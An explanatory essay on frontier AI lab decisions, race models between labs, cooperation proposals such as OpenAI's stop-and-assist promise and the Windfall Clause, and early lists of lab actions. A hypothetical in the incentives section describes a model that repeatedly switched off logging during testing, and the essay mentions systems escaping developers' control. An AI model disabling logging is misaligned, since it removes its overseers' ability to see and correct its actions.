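# What frontier AI labs can do to improve outcomes from advanced AI

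## What a frontier lab can do, and the terms needed to discuss it

A frontier lab is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest current capability. These models write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. They may also bring dangers, some of which California's legislature has named in law: hacking, biological attacks, and systems that escape their developers' control. Some governments regulate these companies, but the companies themselves make many of the choices that affect these dangers, often before anyone outside knows that a new model exists.

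The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard from a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technology, covers nine companies. Five are American-owned (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI), three are Chinese (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai) and one is French (Mistral). Several companies are close to the lead, and the leader changes. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at the top of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent ranking, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. OpenAI's new flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, came eight days after Anthropic's, according to the dates in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a software blog's round-up of vendor announcements.

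"At or near the highest capability" is vague, and lawyers have tried to define it more precisely. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a survey of terms from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), sets out definitions based on the computing power used in training, comparison with the best existing models, and specific dangerous abilities. Computing power is easy to measure but is an unreliable indicator of danger. A definition by comparison shifts whenever the best models improve, so a model can fall outside it and still be dangerous. Dangerous abilities are closer to what people worry about, but how to test for them in advance is still an open question.

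California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, became law in September 2025 (AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) is an unofficial copy). It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large", and has heavier duties, if it and its affiliates together have annual revenue above $500 million. The compute threshold will become outdated. LawAI notes that the United States set an export-control threshold for "high-performance computers" in the 1990s and had to update it six times within a decade. SB 53 requires a yearly review of its definitions, with the first due by January 2027.

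### The decisions a lab takes

A lab decides how large a model to train, which abilities to train into it, and whether to start on a kind of system that might prove hard to control. It also decides which dangers to test for and what result would make it hold back. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they set such thresholds, but lets them choose the thresholds.

A lab also has to decide who may use a model, and it often limits access to certain users. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing, and that OpenAI opened it only to approved security customers. Anthropic sells one underlying model as both Fable 5.2, the general product, and Mythos 5.2, which has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. TecAdmin lists Mythos 5.2 as open only to customers that Anthropic has verified and to some business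 users of its security product. A lab can also publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can run it, but it cannot take them back afterwards.

Labs also use their own models. Under SB 53, a company "deploys" a model only when it makes the model available to a third party, so a lab can use a system in its own research for months without deploying it. The act covers internal use separately by requiring large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, by default every three months.

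A lab also decides which outsiders to give access to, such as testers, auditors or government scientists. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the company still chooses those third parties and decides how much they see.

LawAI calls a choice of this sort a "key decision" when it directly affects how advanced AI turns out and is hard to reverse. The term covers decisions made long before any release, including whether to begin work on a risky ability.

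### Why a lab's interest and the world's can part

Companies have an ordinary commercial reason to be careful, because customers avoid products that hurt them. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) starts from the standard finding in the economics of product safety that markets reward investment in safety. The reward weakens when buyers cannot tell a safe product from an unsafe one, and when the harm falls on people who did not buy the product. In the paper's example, a company may sincerely want a face recognition system that nobody can misuse, but if the law does not hold it liable for misuse, the safeguards may cost it more than they bring in.

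Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares many potential harms from AI to pollution and tobacco on this ground. It adds that firms tend to spend too little on preventing harms that arrive long after the decisions that caused them. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulating frontier AI, points out that some harms might exceed what a developer could ever pay in compensation, and threatening to make a company pay more than it has does not deter it any further. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), younger firms' fear of going out of business compounds the pressure of competition and pushes their care about rare, extreme accidents further below the efficient level.

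Suppose a lab has finished training a model and could start selling it now. In testing, the model has several times switched off the logging on the computer it was working on, and the engineers think they could fix this in three more months. Waiting would cost the lab $2 billion in sales, but would cut the chance of an accident that does $1 trillion of damage from 1% to 0.5%.

- For the world, the delay prevents expected damage of 0.005 × $1 trillion = $5 billion. It is worth having as long as customers lose less than the remaining $3 billion by waiting.
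- The lab can lose no more than it owns. If it is worth $200 billion, the same reduction in risk is worth 0.005 × $200 billion = $1 billion to its shareholders, or half of what the wait costs them.

So the lab releases on Monday, and nobody in the story has been reckless. This result depends on the numbers. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. A lab of that size could pay the whole trillion dollars in damages, so its stake would rise to the full $5 billion and it would do better to wait. But this holds only if courts would hold the lab liable for the damage.

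It is harder to say how strong these pressures are in practice. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* says that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market are lacking. It also notes that a company can lose its reputation and its users' trust through a risky release, which is a pressure in the other direction. Theoretical results are mixed too. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider of a language model and several competing firms that build products on it. Competition generally leads the product firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider, which is in the position of a frontier lab, may spend too little because it does not receive the full value of what it spends. However, the paper models only one provider, so this result does not account for rivalry between labs.

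### Races

That rivalry is often called an AI race, a competition in which each lab gains by moving sooner at the expense of safety. Theorists have also modelled it mathematically. In the invented case, most of the $2 billion is money that customers would spend with other companies during the delay. They would have many models to choose from. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta together launched 12 between 7 October and 18 November 2026, according to Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), a Hindi-language news report. At that rate, the four companies would launch about two dozen during a three-month delay.

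A race can also reduce what the delay achieves. If a rival starts selling a model with the same flaw during those three months, the cautious lab still gives up three months on the market, but the world is protected from the flaw for much less time.

The labs know this. OpenAI's founding Charter, as quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), expresses concern about late-stage development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". Zach Stein-Perlman's *Framing AI strategy* (2023) questions whether a race is inevitable. It notes that on some views "winning" with an unsafe system is bad even for the winner, so a lab that understood the danger would have no reason to race. On that view, much depends on what the people in charge believe. The argument applies less to smaller harms, where the winner benefits and the harm falls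 on others.

### Alignment and the alignment tax

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. It is a problem because developers shape a modern model's behaviour by adjusting a vast set of numbers until the outputs score well, rather than by writing it line by line, and a system can score well for reasons other than the intended ones. The model that switched off the logging would be misaligned if its developers wanted the logging left on.

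Alignment does not cover every danger. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk, in brief, as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The definition includes both a model that evades its developer's control and a model that gives expert help to someone building a biological weapon. In the second case the model may be doing exactly what its user intends, so preventing the harm takes refusals, monitoring and limits on access.

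The alignment tax is the extra cost, delay or lost performance of building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. In the invented case, it is the three months and the $2 billion. In Stein-Perlman's formulation, developers build the aligned system when *W* > *T*, where *T* is the tax and *W* is the most they would pay. Technical research can lower *T*. Liability, customers who ask hard questions, or a chief executive who takes the danger seriously can raise *W*. If *T* is $2 billion and *W* is only $1 billion, as in the invented case, a method that did the same repair in five weeks would do as much good as a law that doubled the lab's exposure, or slightly more. This assumes that a developer with enough money and time could align the system. If nobody knows how to align it, *T* is infinite, and the only safe course is not to build it.

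### Affordances

Some writing on what labs can do calls these actions "affordances". The psychologist James J. Gibson introduced the word in a 1979 book to mean the opportunities for action that an animal's surroundings offer it. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a person looking at a bench typically perceives somewhere to sit rather than a flat surface about 45 centimetres off the floor. Affordances depend on the creature, but not on what it wants or notices. An apple affords eating to most humans, even when they aren't hungry, but not to cats. In a 1984 study by William Warren, people correctly judged which stairs they could climb, and their answers varied with their leg length.

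In AI strategy, "affordance" has taken on a different meaning. Stein-Perlman, who published a list of "affordances for AI labs" in 2023, uses it for a possible action that someone could suggest to an actor so that the actor takes a similar one. The hope is that there are excellent things a lab would gladly do but has not thought of. Unlike Gibson's affordances, these depend on the actor's mind. For example, if a lab could delete its best model but would refuse any suggestion to do so, deletion is an affordance in Gibson's sense but not in the strategic one. In a comment that Stein-Perlman includes, his colleague Katja Grace describes people gaining an affordance by watching others act. Her example is the Asilomar Conference, a 1975 meeting on the safety of genetic engineering, which other fields could then think of imitating. Psychologists have a term closer to this strategic sense, "invitations",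 meaning the few relevant actions that an agent notices as possible.

### Can it, will it, would it help?

The strategic definition does not distinguish between what a lab is able to do and what it would agree to do. Stein-Perlman separates them elsewhere in the same essay, where he writes that planners should find out what the actors could do, what it would be good for them to do, and what their incentives are. For any proposed action, a yes to one of these questions is weak evidence about the others.

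*Can the lab take the action?* A lab can hold back its own model, but it cannot merge with a rival that refuses or test for a danger that nobody knows how to measure.

A lab's past promises are an imperfect guide to what it will do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds. Opinion inside a company can also differ from its policy. Hashim and colleagues quote a *New York Times* essay by Jasmine Sun, who reported that some Anthropic employees had asked whether the company should stop training better models even without a guarantee that competitors would do the same. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, rejected the suggestion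 and said that Anthropic could pace itself "without shooting itself in the foot".

*Would it help?* This question has the least evidence behind it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts helped to prepare, describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI abilities grow quickly but evidence about their risks comes slowly, so acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting may leave people exposed. A lab weighing a three-month delay faces much the same dilemma. Even when labs have adopted a measure, its benefit can be uncertain. According to SB 53's preamble, the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, which shows that they were able and willing to do so but does not establish that the frameworks have prevented any harm.

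### Levers outside the lab

Here, a lever is any kind of action by which an actor can change how advanced AI is developed or used. Labs have only some of these levers, and governments have the most. *Affordances for states* (Stein-Perlman, 2023) includes regulating companies, nationalising them, funding research and making treaties. Some government measures are under serious discussion but remain proposals. Hashim and colleagues report that, in November 2026, a study commissioned by California's governor recommended giving the state the power to issue emergency shutdown orders and to "cap" recursive self-improvement, the stage at which an AI system can train a more powerful successor on its own.

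The federal government has so far preferred agreement with companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). At a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed that by the end of the year they would set up an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

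Nvidia, which is on the list, mainly makes the chips on which other companies train their models. Control over chips is another lever, because a lab that cannot get them cannot train at the frontier, however it answers the three questions. LawAI adds that control over computing power works as a lever only while frontier models need a lot of it.

The public's influence is less direct. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe Team Human, a movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down. A lab could endorse such an agreement or lobby against it, but only governments could make one.

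## Cooperation between rival labs: proposals of 2013 to 2020

Each lab in a race might prefer to be more careful if the others were too. Between 2013 and 2020, a few researchers asked what rival labs could do about this through agreements or advance promises. Much of this work goes back to a simple mathematical model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The model gives a reason to think that sharing profits or merging labs could make a race safer.

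### The race model

Several teams are racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which it cannot change, and chooses a level of safety precautions *s* between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works and makes money with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster that hits every team.

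A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for "enmity". If *e* = 0, the team does not care who wins, and if *e* = 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for it as a disaster. Commercial stakes can make *e* high even without hatred, since a winner that takes the whole market leaves the losers with nothing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), which models a race between two countries, uses the same payoffs and calls this quantity the winner's advantage.

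Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it has to work out when the trailing team would rather overtake than lose.

- If the laggard lets the leader win, it gets 1 − *e* with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*).
- To overtake, the laggard has to make up the gap by cutting its own precautions to just below *s* − Δ. It then wins a prize of 1 with about that probability, which is worth *s* − Δ.

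Overtaking is the better choice when *s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader can therefore take precautions only up to Δ/*e*, so *s* = min(1, Δ/*e*). Armstrong and his co-authors state the same result for any number of teams, with Δ as the gap between the best two.

With a lead of 0.2, the outcome depends heavily on enmity:

| Enmity *e* | Leader's safety *s* | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
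| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1 | none |

In the middle row, the leader's safety is 0.5. The laggard gets 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 by losing and at most 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 by overtaking, so it stays behind. If the leader raised its safety to 0.7, the laggard would get 0.42 by losing and almost 0.5 by overtaking, so it would overtake. The world would still face a 50% risk, but from the laggard.

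The laggard doesn't win in any of the three rows. The leader takes the risk, in order to stop the laggard from trying.

### Sharing the prize, and merging

According to the formula, a race gets safer if *e* falls or Δ grows. Armstrong and his co-authors suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technologies or discoveries, agreeing on common aims and merging into joint projects.

"Racing to the Precipice" does not model a payment from winner to loser, but one is simple to add. Suppose that *e* = 1 because the winner takes everything, and that the two labs sign a binding promise that the winner will give the loser four-ninths of the prize. Losing to a safe rival is then worth four-ninths of the prize and winning is worth five-ninths. Losing is worth 80% as much as winning, so *e* falls to 0.2. With a lead of 0.2, the risk of disaster falls from 80% to zero. The leader also benefits,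 because it gets five-ninths of the prize for certain instead of a one-in-five chance of the whole prize. The promise has to be binding because a lab that has already won gains nothing by paying.

Merging lowers the risk by reducing the number of teams. If capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, going from two teams to five shrinks the average gap between the best two from a third to a sixth, and raises the expected risk at full enmity from 67% to 83%. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the most useful way to reduce the number of teams is to encourage groups to merge.

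It matters which ones merge, though. Imagine three labs with capabilities of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.3, again at full enmity. The risk is 80%.

- If the top two merge, and together are no more capable than the better of them was, the lead grows to 0.7 and the risk falls to 30%.
- If the second and third merge, and pooling their staff brings them up to 0.9, the lead shrinks to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90%.

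So a merger among the followers, which might look like healthy consolidation, could make things worse.

Labs may be able to get the effect of a merger without merging. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs during a "takeoff period", from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing labs get through this period in 18 months, but a common rule on how much computing power goes to research would stretch it to 69 months. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and the labs would slow to the coordinated pace without a rule. Gan concedes that real publication is delayed, leaves out private work and also reaches foreign rivals. His main inputs, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, come from another group's worked scenario, so the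 durations illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts.

### Whether labs should know where their rivals stand

The most surprising result of the 2013 model concerns information. Its formulas cover three situations, in which teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everybody's. For two teams at full enmity, with capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2, they give these risks:

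| What each team knows | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% |
| Its own capability | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 42% |

A team has a reason to cut its precautions if it knows that it is weak or that a rival is close. A team that knows nothing about its own or its rivals' capabilities has an even chance of winning anyway, and cutting precautions would not raise that chance enough to justify the danger. Armstrong and his co-authors call knowledge of these capabilities an information hazard, meaning knowledge that does harm.

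The risk is always lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, but either of the other two cases can be the riskier one. If enmity is 0.5 and capabilities lie between 0 and 0.5, so that cutting corners matters more than skill, the risk is 78% when teams know only their own capability and 67% when they also know each other's.

This is awkward for anyone who wants labs to be more open. Two later models suggest that it holds only in particular conditions.

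In the 2013 model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add chance to the model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. A lead improves a team's odds of winning by an amount that depends on a parameter they call decisiveness. By their formula, a team whose score is 0.2 higher wins 55% of the time at a decisiveness of 1, and 77% of the time at 6. As decisiveness grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches min(1, Δ/*e*), which confirms the 2013 result as a special case.

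They find that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge in most races. When rivals learn that they are far apart, the laggard has less reason to compete and the leader can relax. When rivals learn that they are close, both are tempted to cut corners, but the temptation is strong only if a small advantage decides the race. In the example they plot, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness, the degree to which a small advantage determines the winner, exceeds about 6.

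They illustrate this with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of intercontinental missiles, and the US Air Force privately believed that it was far behind. The United States built quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 such missiles to the Soviet Union's four. They argue that the Soviet Union might have prevented the build-up by credibly showing how few missiles it had. The paper has four such cases, one for each combination of a small or large gap with public or private knowledge. The cases make the mechanism believable, but they cannot test the model because they were chosen to fit it.

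*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes a model in which two firms can watch each other and speed up, slow down or pause at any moment, whereas every team in the 2013 model chooses only once. Disaster becomes possible when the better firm's capability gets ahead of safety knowledge, which advances at its own steady rate.

- When the danger is low, the firms race.
- When it is high, racing regardless is no longer stable, and holding back is.
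- In between, both outcomes can sustain themselves. A firm that expects its rival to race will race too, even though both would prefer to hold back.

In the middle range, each firm may hold back because its rival would see it start racing and would race in return. More information makes the race safer here. If a firm can hide its internal models until release, it can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts, and beyond a certain delay restraint may break down.

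The two results are compatible. Seeing that a rival is close tempts a lab to take risks if it gets only one decision, but reassures it if it can respond to the rival's later moves. Frontier labs release AI models every few months and can change their plans, so the later paper's assumptions seem closer to their situation. The 2013 warning would apply more to a final sprint, if one ever happens.

### What the race model leaves out

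Armstrong and his co-authors acknowledge that real teams have only a rough idea of each other's capability, that some pairs of rivals mind losing to each other more than others do, and that a race unfolds over time. Their model simplifies all three, but its other simplifications matter more for a lab deciding what to do.

In the model, only the winner can cause a disaster, whereas today several labs run powerful systems at once. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the risk as well, the danger rises, because each side takes less care when part of the benefit goes to the other.

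A bigger lead is not always safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies when a country deploys a technology before anyone has learned to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, the one behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. If they are very hostile, it may use the technology even while behind. According to Emery-Xu and his co-authors, an earlier version of that work found that a wider gap between very hostile rivals increases risk, the opposite of what Δ/*e* implies.

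The race in the 2013 model also has a finishing line. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* points out that AI development may instead be a perpetual contest to stay ahead, and that being first may be worth less than people assume. A company that arrives second can build on the leader's research and see how regulators have reacted. If that advantage is large enough, companies have little reason to race.

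In the model, precautions always reduce speed at a fixed rate, so it cannot represent research that lowers the alignment tax. It also leaves out customers, courts and regulators.

The most important simplification may be how *e* compares losing with disaster. The 80% figure applies only to two labs for which losing is exactly as bad as a disaster. If a disaster is ten times as bad for them as losing, *e* is 0.1, and a lead of 0.1 is enough for full safety. If people who expect a disaster to kill them still race, they probably think their own system is safer than it is. The model excludes this mistake because every team in it knows its exact risk.

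### Five conditions for cooperation

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, whose three authors wrote it at OpenAI, starts from a simpler game. Each of two labs either develops its systems responsibly or cuts corners. Let *p* be the chance, in one lab's eyes, that the other will be responsible. Being responsible pays the lab *a* if the other is too and *b* if the other is not. Cutting corners pays *c* against a responsible rival and *d* against one that also cuts corners. The lab does better by being responsible when

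*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

With invented payoffs of *a* = 8, *b* = 0, *c* = 6 and *d* = 2, this holds when *p* is above one half, so the lab has to think its rival will probably be careful. If *b* rises from 0 to 1, making it less harmful to be the only careful lab, *p* only has to be above one third. But if *c* is 9, the condition fails for every *p*, because cutting corners has the higher payoff whatever the rival does.

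The paper derives five factors from the inequality, one for *p* and one for each payoff. It then suggests actions for labs, many of which help with several factors. The table pairs each factor with an action that directly affects it.

| Factor | What has to change | What a lab can do |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | *p* rises: the lab is more confident that others will be careful | Publish how it makes decisions, explain its releases, let outside visitors in |
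| Shared upside | *a* rises: it expects more from a race in which all are careful | Join projects whose results benefit everyone |
| Low exposure | *b* rises: it loses less if only it is careful | Solve safety problems jointly, so that care costs less |
| Low advantage | *c* falls: it gains less by exploiting others' care | Support penalties for cutting corners, or agree in advance to share the winnings |
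| Shared downside | *d* falls: it expects worse from a race in which nobody is careful | Study and publicise the risks of careless development |

Labs can do all of this and still compete on everything beyond an agreed minimum level of safety, although joint work has to comply with competition law. The paper also advises labs to open up gradually, each in response to the other, because a lab gains less by betraying the other when each step is small.

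The paper describes several limits of its game. A lab can be more or less careful, it can cut corners without realising it, and it may be unclear whether a rival has kept its word. Repeated dealings encourage cooperation, because a lab that cheats can expect retaliation later. But if AI advances very fast, there may be little time to retaliate, and the game becomes more like a single round.

The best evidence in the paper comes from other industries. American chemical companies run a safety programme called Responsible Care, and nuclear power companies have the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. Experts generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful. One possible reason is its agreement with the government's nuclear regulator, which can monitor the programme and impose real penalties. This suggests asking who could enforce any promise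 that labs make to each other.

### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

OpenAI's Charter, published in 2018, contains the promise that comes closest to a merger. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The Charter left the details to case-by-case agreements, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

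The promise makes sense in the race model. A laggard that withdraws no longer pressures the leader to cut corners. If the leader shares the laggard's values, *e* is small and the laggard loses little by giving way. But the promise covers only one lab, so if a third lab is just behind, the leader still faces pressure to cut corners.

The trigger also depends on OpenAI's own judgement of whether a rival is value-aligned and safety-conscious, and of how close it is to success. When several labs are near the front and the lead keeps changing, any of them can sincerely believe that it will succeed first, and then the trigger is never met.

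Hardly anyone outside OpenAI could have enforced this commitment. The Charter is the company's own declaration and names no other party that it must assist. A rival would have had a contract only after signing one of the case-by-case agreements. Until then, OpenAI's board and executives were responsible for making sure the company kept its commitment.

OpenAI has never publicly invoked the clause, though OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) lists it among the arrangements meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. In April 2026, Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI's new statement of principles no longer included a promise to step aside for a safety-conscious rival. The 2018 Charter was still on the company's website in June 2026, so its formal status is unclear. No other frontier lab appears to have made an equivalent promise.

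The change reflects a different view of the danger. In a blog post that month, according to Euronews, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman compared AGI to a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things". He proposed sharing the technology widely so that nobody has the ring. The 2018 promise would have concentrated the work in one trusted project. In the race model, more competitors generally mean more danger, but the model leaves out Altman's worry about what a single winner might do with its power.

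### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that a lab commit, well before it has any serious prospect of enormous profits, to donate part of them for the benefit of humanity. The donations might pay for retraining people who lose their jobs to automation, for example, and would stop the gains from going only to shareholders and executives.

The commitment works like an income tax, with higher rates on higher slices of profit. The slices depend on the size of the world economy, so inflation and ordinary growth do not trigger the commitment. In the paper's example, a lab earns $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when the world's yearly output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

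| Profit as a share of world output | Rate | Part of the $5 trillion in this slice | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |

The lab owes $488.12 billion, a little under a tenth of its profit. The top rate is 50%, so the lab keeps at least half of any extra dollar and has no reason to hold its profits down.

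O'Keefe and colleagues argue that shareholders would struggle to block a promise of that size, because American courts give managers wide discretion over corporate giving and judge a decision by its expected cost at the time. For a firm in 2019 with a 1% chance of such profits, they estimate that cost at about $650 million in present value, some 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. They compare the clause to share options. In 2005 Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options that later brought him over $5.3 billion before tax. If anyone had known the outcome, that would have been absurd pay for a company valued at $100 million earlier that year.

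This argument gets weaker as a windfall becomes more likely. By the paper's figures, a lab with a 50% chance of a windfall would give up about $32 billion by signing. Investors valued Anthropic at more than a trillion dollars in November 2026, and a company with that valuation cannot treat very large profits as a remote possibility. Signing would probably have cost labs the least around the time the proposal came out.

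The clause would do less to reduce the pressure to race than a promise to pay the loser, because the money goes to the public. If a lab cares only about its own profit and *e* is 1, halving the prize halves the value of every option, so the lab makes the same choice as before. The clause lowers *e* only if the labs value what a rival's donations would achieve or expect to receive some of them.

O'Keefe and his co-authors worry that a signatory could escape paying through loopholes or creative accounting, and they say much work remains on monitoring and enforcement. They also leave open who would distribute the money. They say the clause probably cannot, by itself, solve the problem of a firm that refuses to pay. A court could order payment if the contract gave someone the right to sue, but by then the lab might have profits approaching 2% of world output to spend on resisting.

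Governments are better at collecting money, and the paper accepts that taxation might be preferable overall. It supports the clause because individual firms can sign without waiting for a political majority, and because the money can cross borders, unlike most tax revenue. *Democratising AI* (2023), a paper on ways to spread control over AI and its benefits, likewise treats the clause as a middle option for firms that volunteer.

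No frontier lab is known to have signed a Windfall Clause. The closest equivalent was OpenAI's cap on its shareholders' returns, which the company described as partly a way to share the benefits. OpenAI's 2026 principles promise "universal prosperity", according to *OpenAI redefines its mission*, a report by the German technology site heise. That aim is much broader than the Windfall Clause, under which anyone could calculate what a lab owed from its accounts and a figure for world output.

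## The first lists of lab actions, 2022 to 2023

The Windfall Clause and the promise to stop and assist are single proposals. In 2022 and 2023, a few people who worried about AI risk began to write longer lists of what a lab could do. Zach Stein-Perlman wrote one for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, because he thought such lists were worth having and had not seen any. *Affordances for AI labs* appeared on the group's wiki on 25 January 2023, and he included a slightly fuller version in his essay on AI strategy on 6 February.

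### A list made by brainstorming

Stein-Perlman chose an actor, brainstormed the kinds of action open to it, and then looked for creative new plans among them. He made a list for states in the same way. He wanted to find affordances, the good actions that a lab would take if someone suggested them. The wiki list has 14 main entries, shortened here.

| Entry | In plain words |
|---|---|
| Deploy an AI system | Put a model into use |
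| Pursue AI capabilities | Build more capable systems: risky ones, ones that would help someone build risky ones, or weak ones for a single useful task |
| Do alignment research | Find technical methods that lower the alignment tax |
| Advance global capabilities | Speed up the whole field, by publishing methods or attracting investment to big AI projects |
| Advance alignment in other ways | For example, support alignment researchers outside the lab |
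| Attempt to align a particular system | Try to pay the alignment tax on one model |
| Interact with other labs | Agree to avoid risky systems, open up to each other or to an auditor, merge, promise to share gains or to stop and assist, or change what rivals believe |
| Affect public opinion, media and politics | Publish research, give demonstrations, make statements, release products |
| Improve culture or operations | Tighten security, change the attitudes of leaders and researchers, plan for alignment and for the use of powerful AI |
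| Understand the future and the risks | Study what is coming and which actions would matter |
| Acquire resources | Gain money, chips, skilled staff, prestige, or influence over governments |
| Affect other actors' resources | For example, change which labs or projects skilled people work for |
| Take part in pivotal acts or processes | Do something that decisively changes the situation, such as using AI to stop anyone else from building a dangerous system |
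| Capture scarce resources | For example, collect the text that people type into language models |

The entries differ in kind. Merging with a rival is an action, but advancing global capabilities is usually a consequence of other actions and can be unintentional. Stein-Perlman allowed for this by describing the entries as actions "or consequences or characteristics of possible actions". One decision can therefore fall under several entries. For example, a lab that releases a popular chatbot deploys a system, attracts investment to the field, affects public opinion, earns money and collects its users' text.

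Some entries could do harm. Speeding up everyone's capabilities leaves less time for safety research, yet it is listed between two entries on alignment with no note that it differs from them. Stein-Perlman was collecting whatever might matter strategically, for better or worse, and he labelled his essay "exploratory, brainstormy". He did not rank the entries, say when each would be wise, or offer evidence that any had worked. A lab could use the list to look for gaps in its plan, but not as a set of instructions. For example, it might notice that it had thought hard about its own models but not about where its departing researchers would go.

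Other entries are too brief to act on. "Improve operational security", for example, doesn't specify what a lab should buy or whom it should hire. In *Ideas for AI labs* (2023), a reading list current to July of that year, Stein-Perlman mentions a private list of sources on security that he says contains little about what labs should do. He also commented there that his list of affordances might be closer to a list of goals than a list of actions labs can take. He referred readers to a later survey of experts for the best collection of ideas.

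He himself pointed out a further limit of brainstorming. Anyone who lists familiar kinds of action may miss innovative ones, because those are things the actor doesn't do yet.

He credited Alex Gray with an example of how outsiders could help with this. Labs are unlikely to create a windfall clause, but they could fairly easily adopt an existing one. However, no lab is known to have signed the 2019 proposal, so a lack of ideas cannot have been the only obstacle.

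Frontier safety policies, in which labs set out which dangerous abilities would make them add safeguards, are a better example. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025 by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky recalls developing the idea in 2023 with METR, which tests AI models. They wanted something companies might adopt, and almost all the leading ones did. Companies were already keen to look responsible, and a policy they could write and revise themselves was a much smaller commitment than a promise to give away up to half of their largest profits.

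### Karnofsky's advice to AI companies

Stein-Perlman's list is actor-first, which means it starts from what labs are able to do. A goal-first list starts from a desired outcome and works back to the actions that would bring it about. Stein-Perlman called the goal-first approach standard and offered his own as a complement. He later observed that asking what a lab could do with an ability is different from asking how it could achieve a goal, and he suggested trying both.

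Holden Karnofsky's February 2023 advice to AI companies starts from goals. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker. He disclosed at the time that his wife worked at Anthropic, had previously worked at OpenAI, and held equity in companies he was advising. He joined Anthropic in 2025, and according to 80,000 Hours his wife is its president and co-founder, which gives him a big financial stake in its success.

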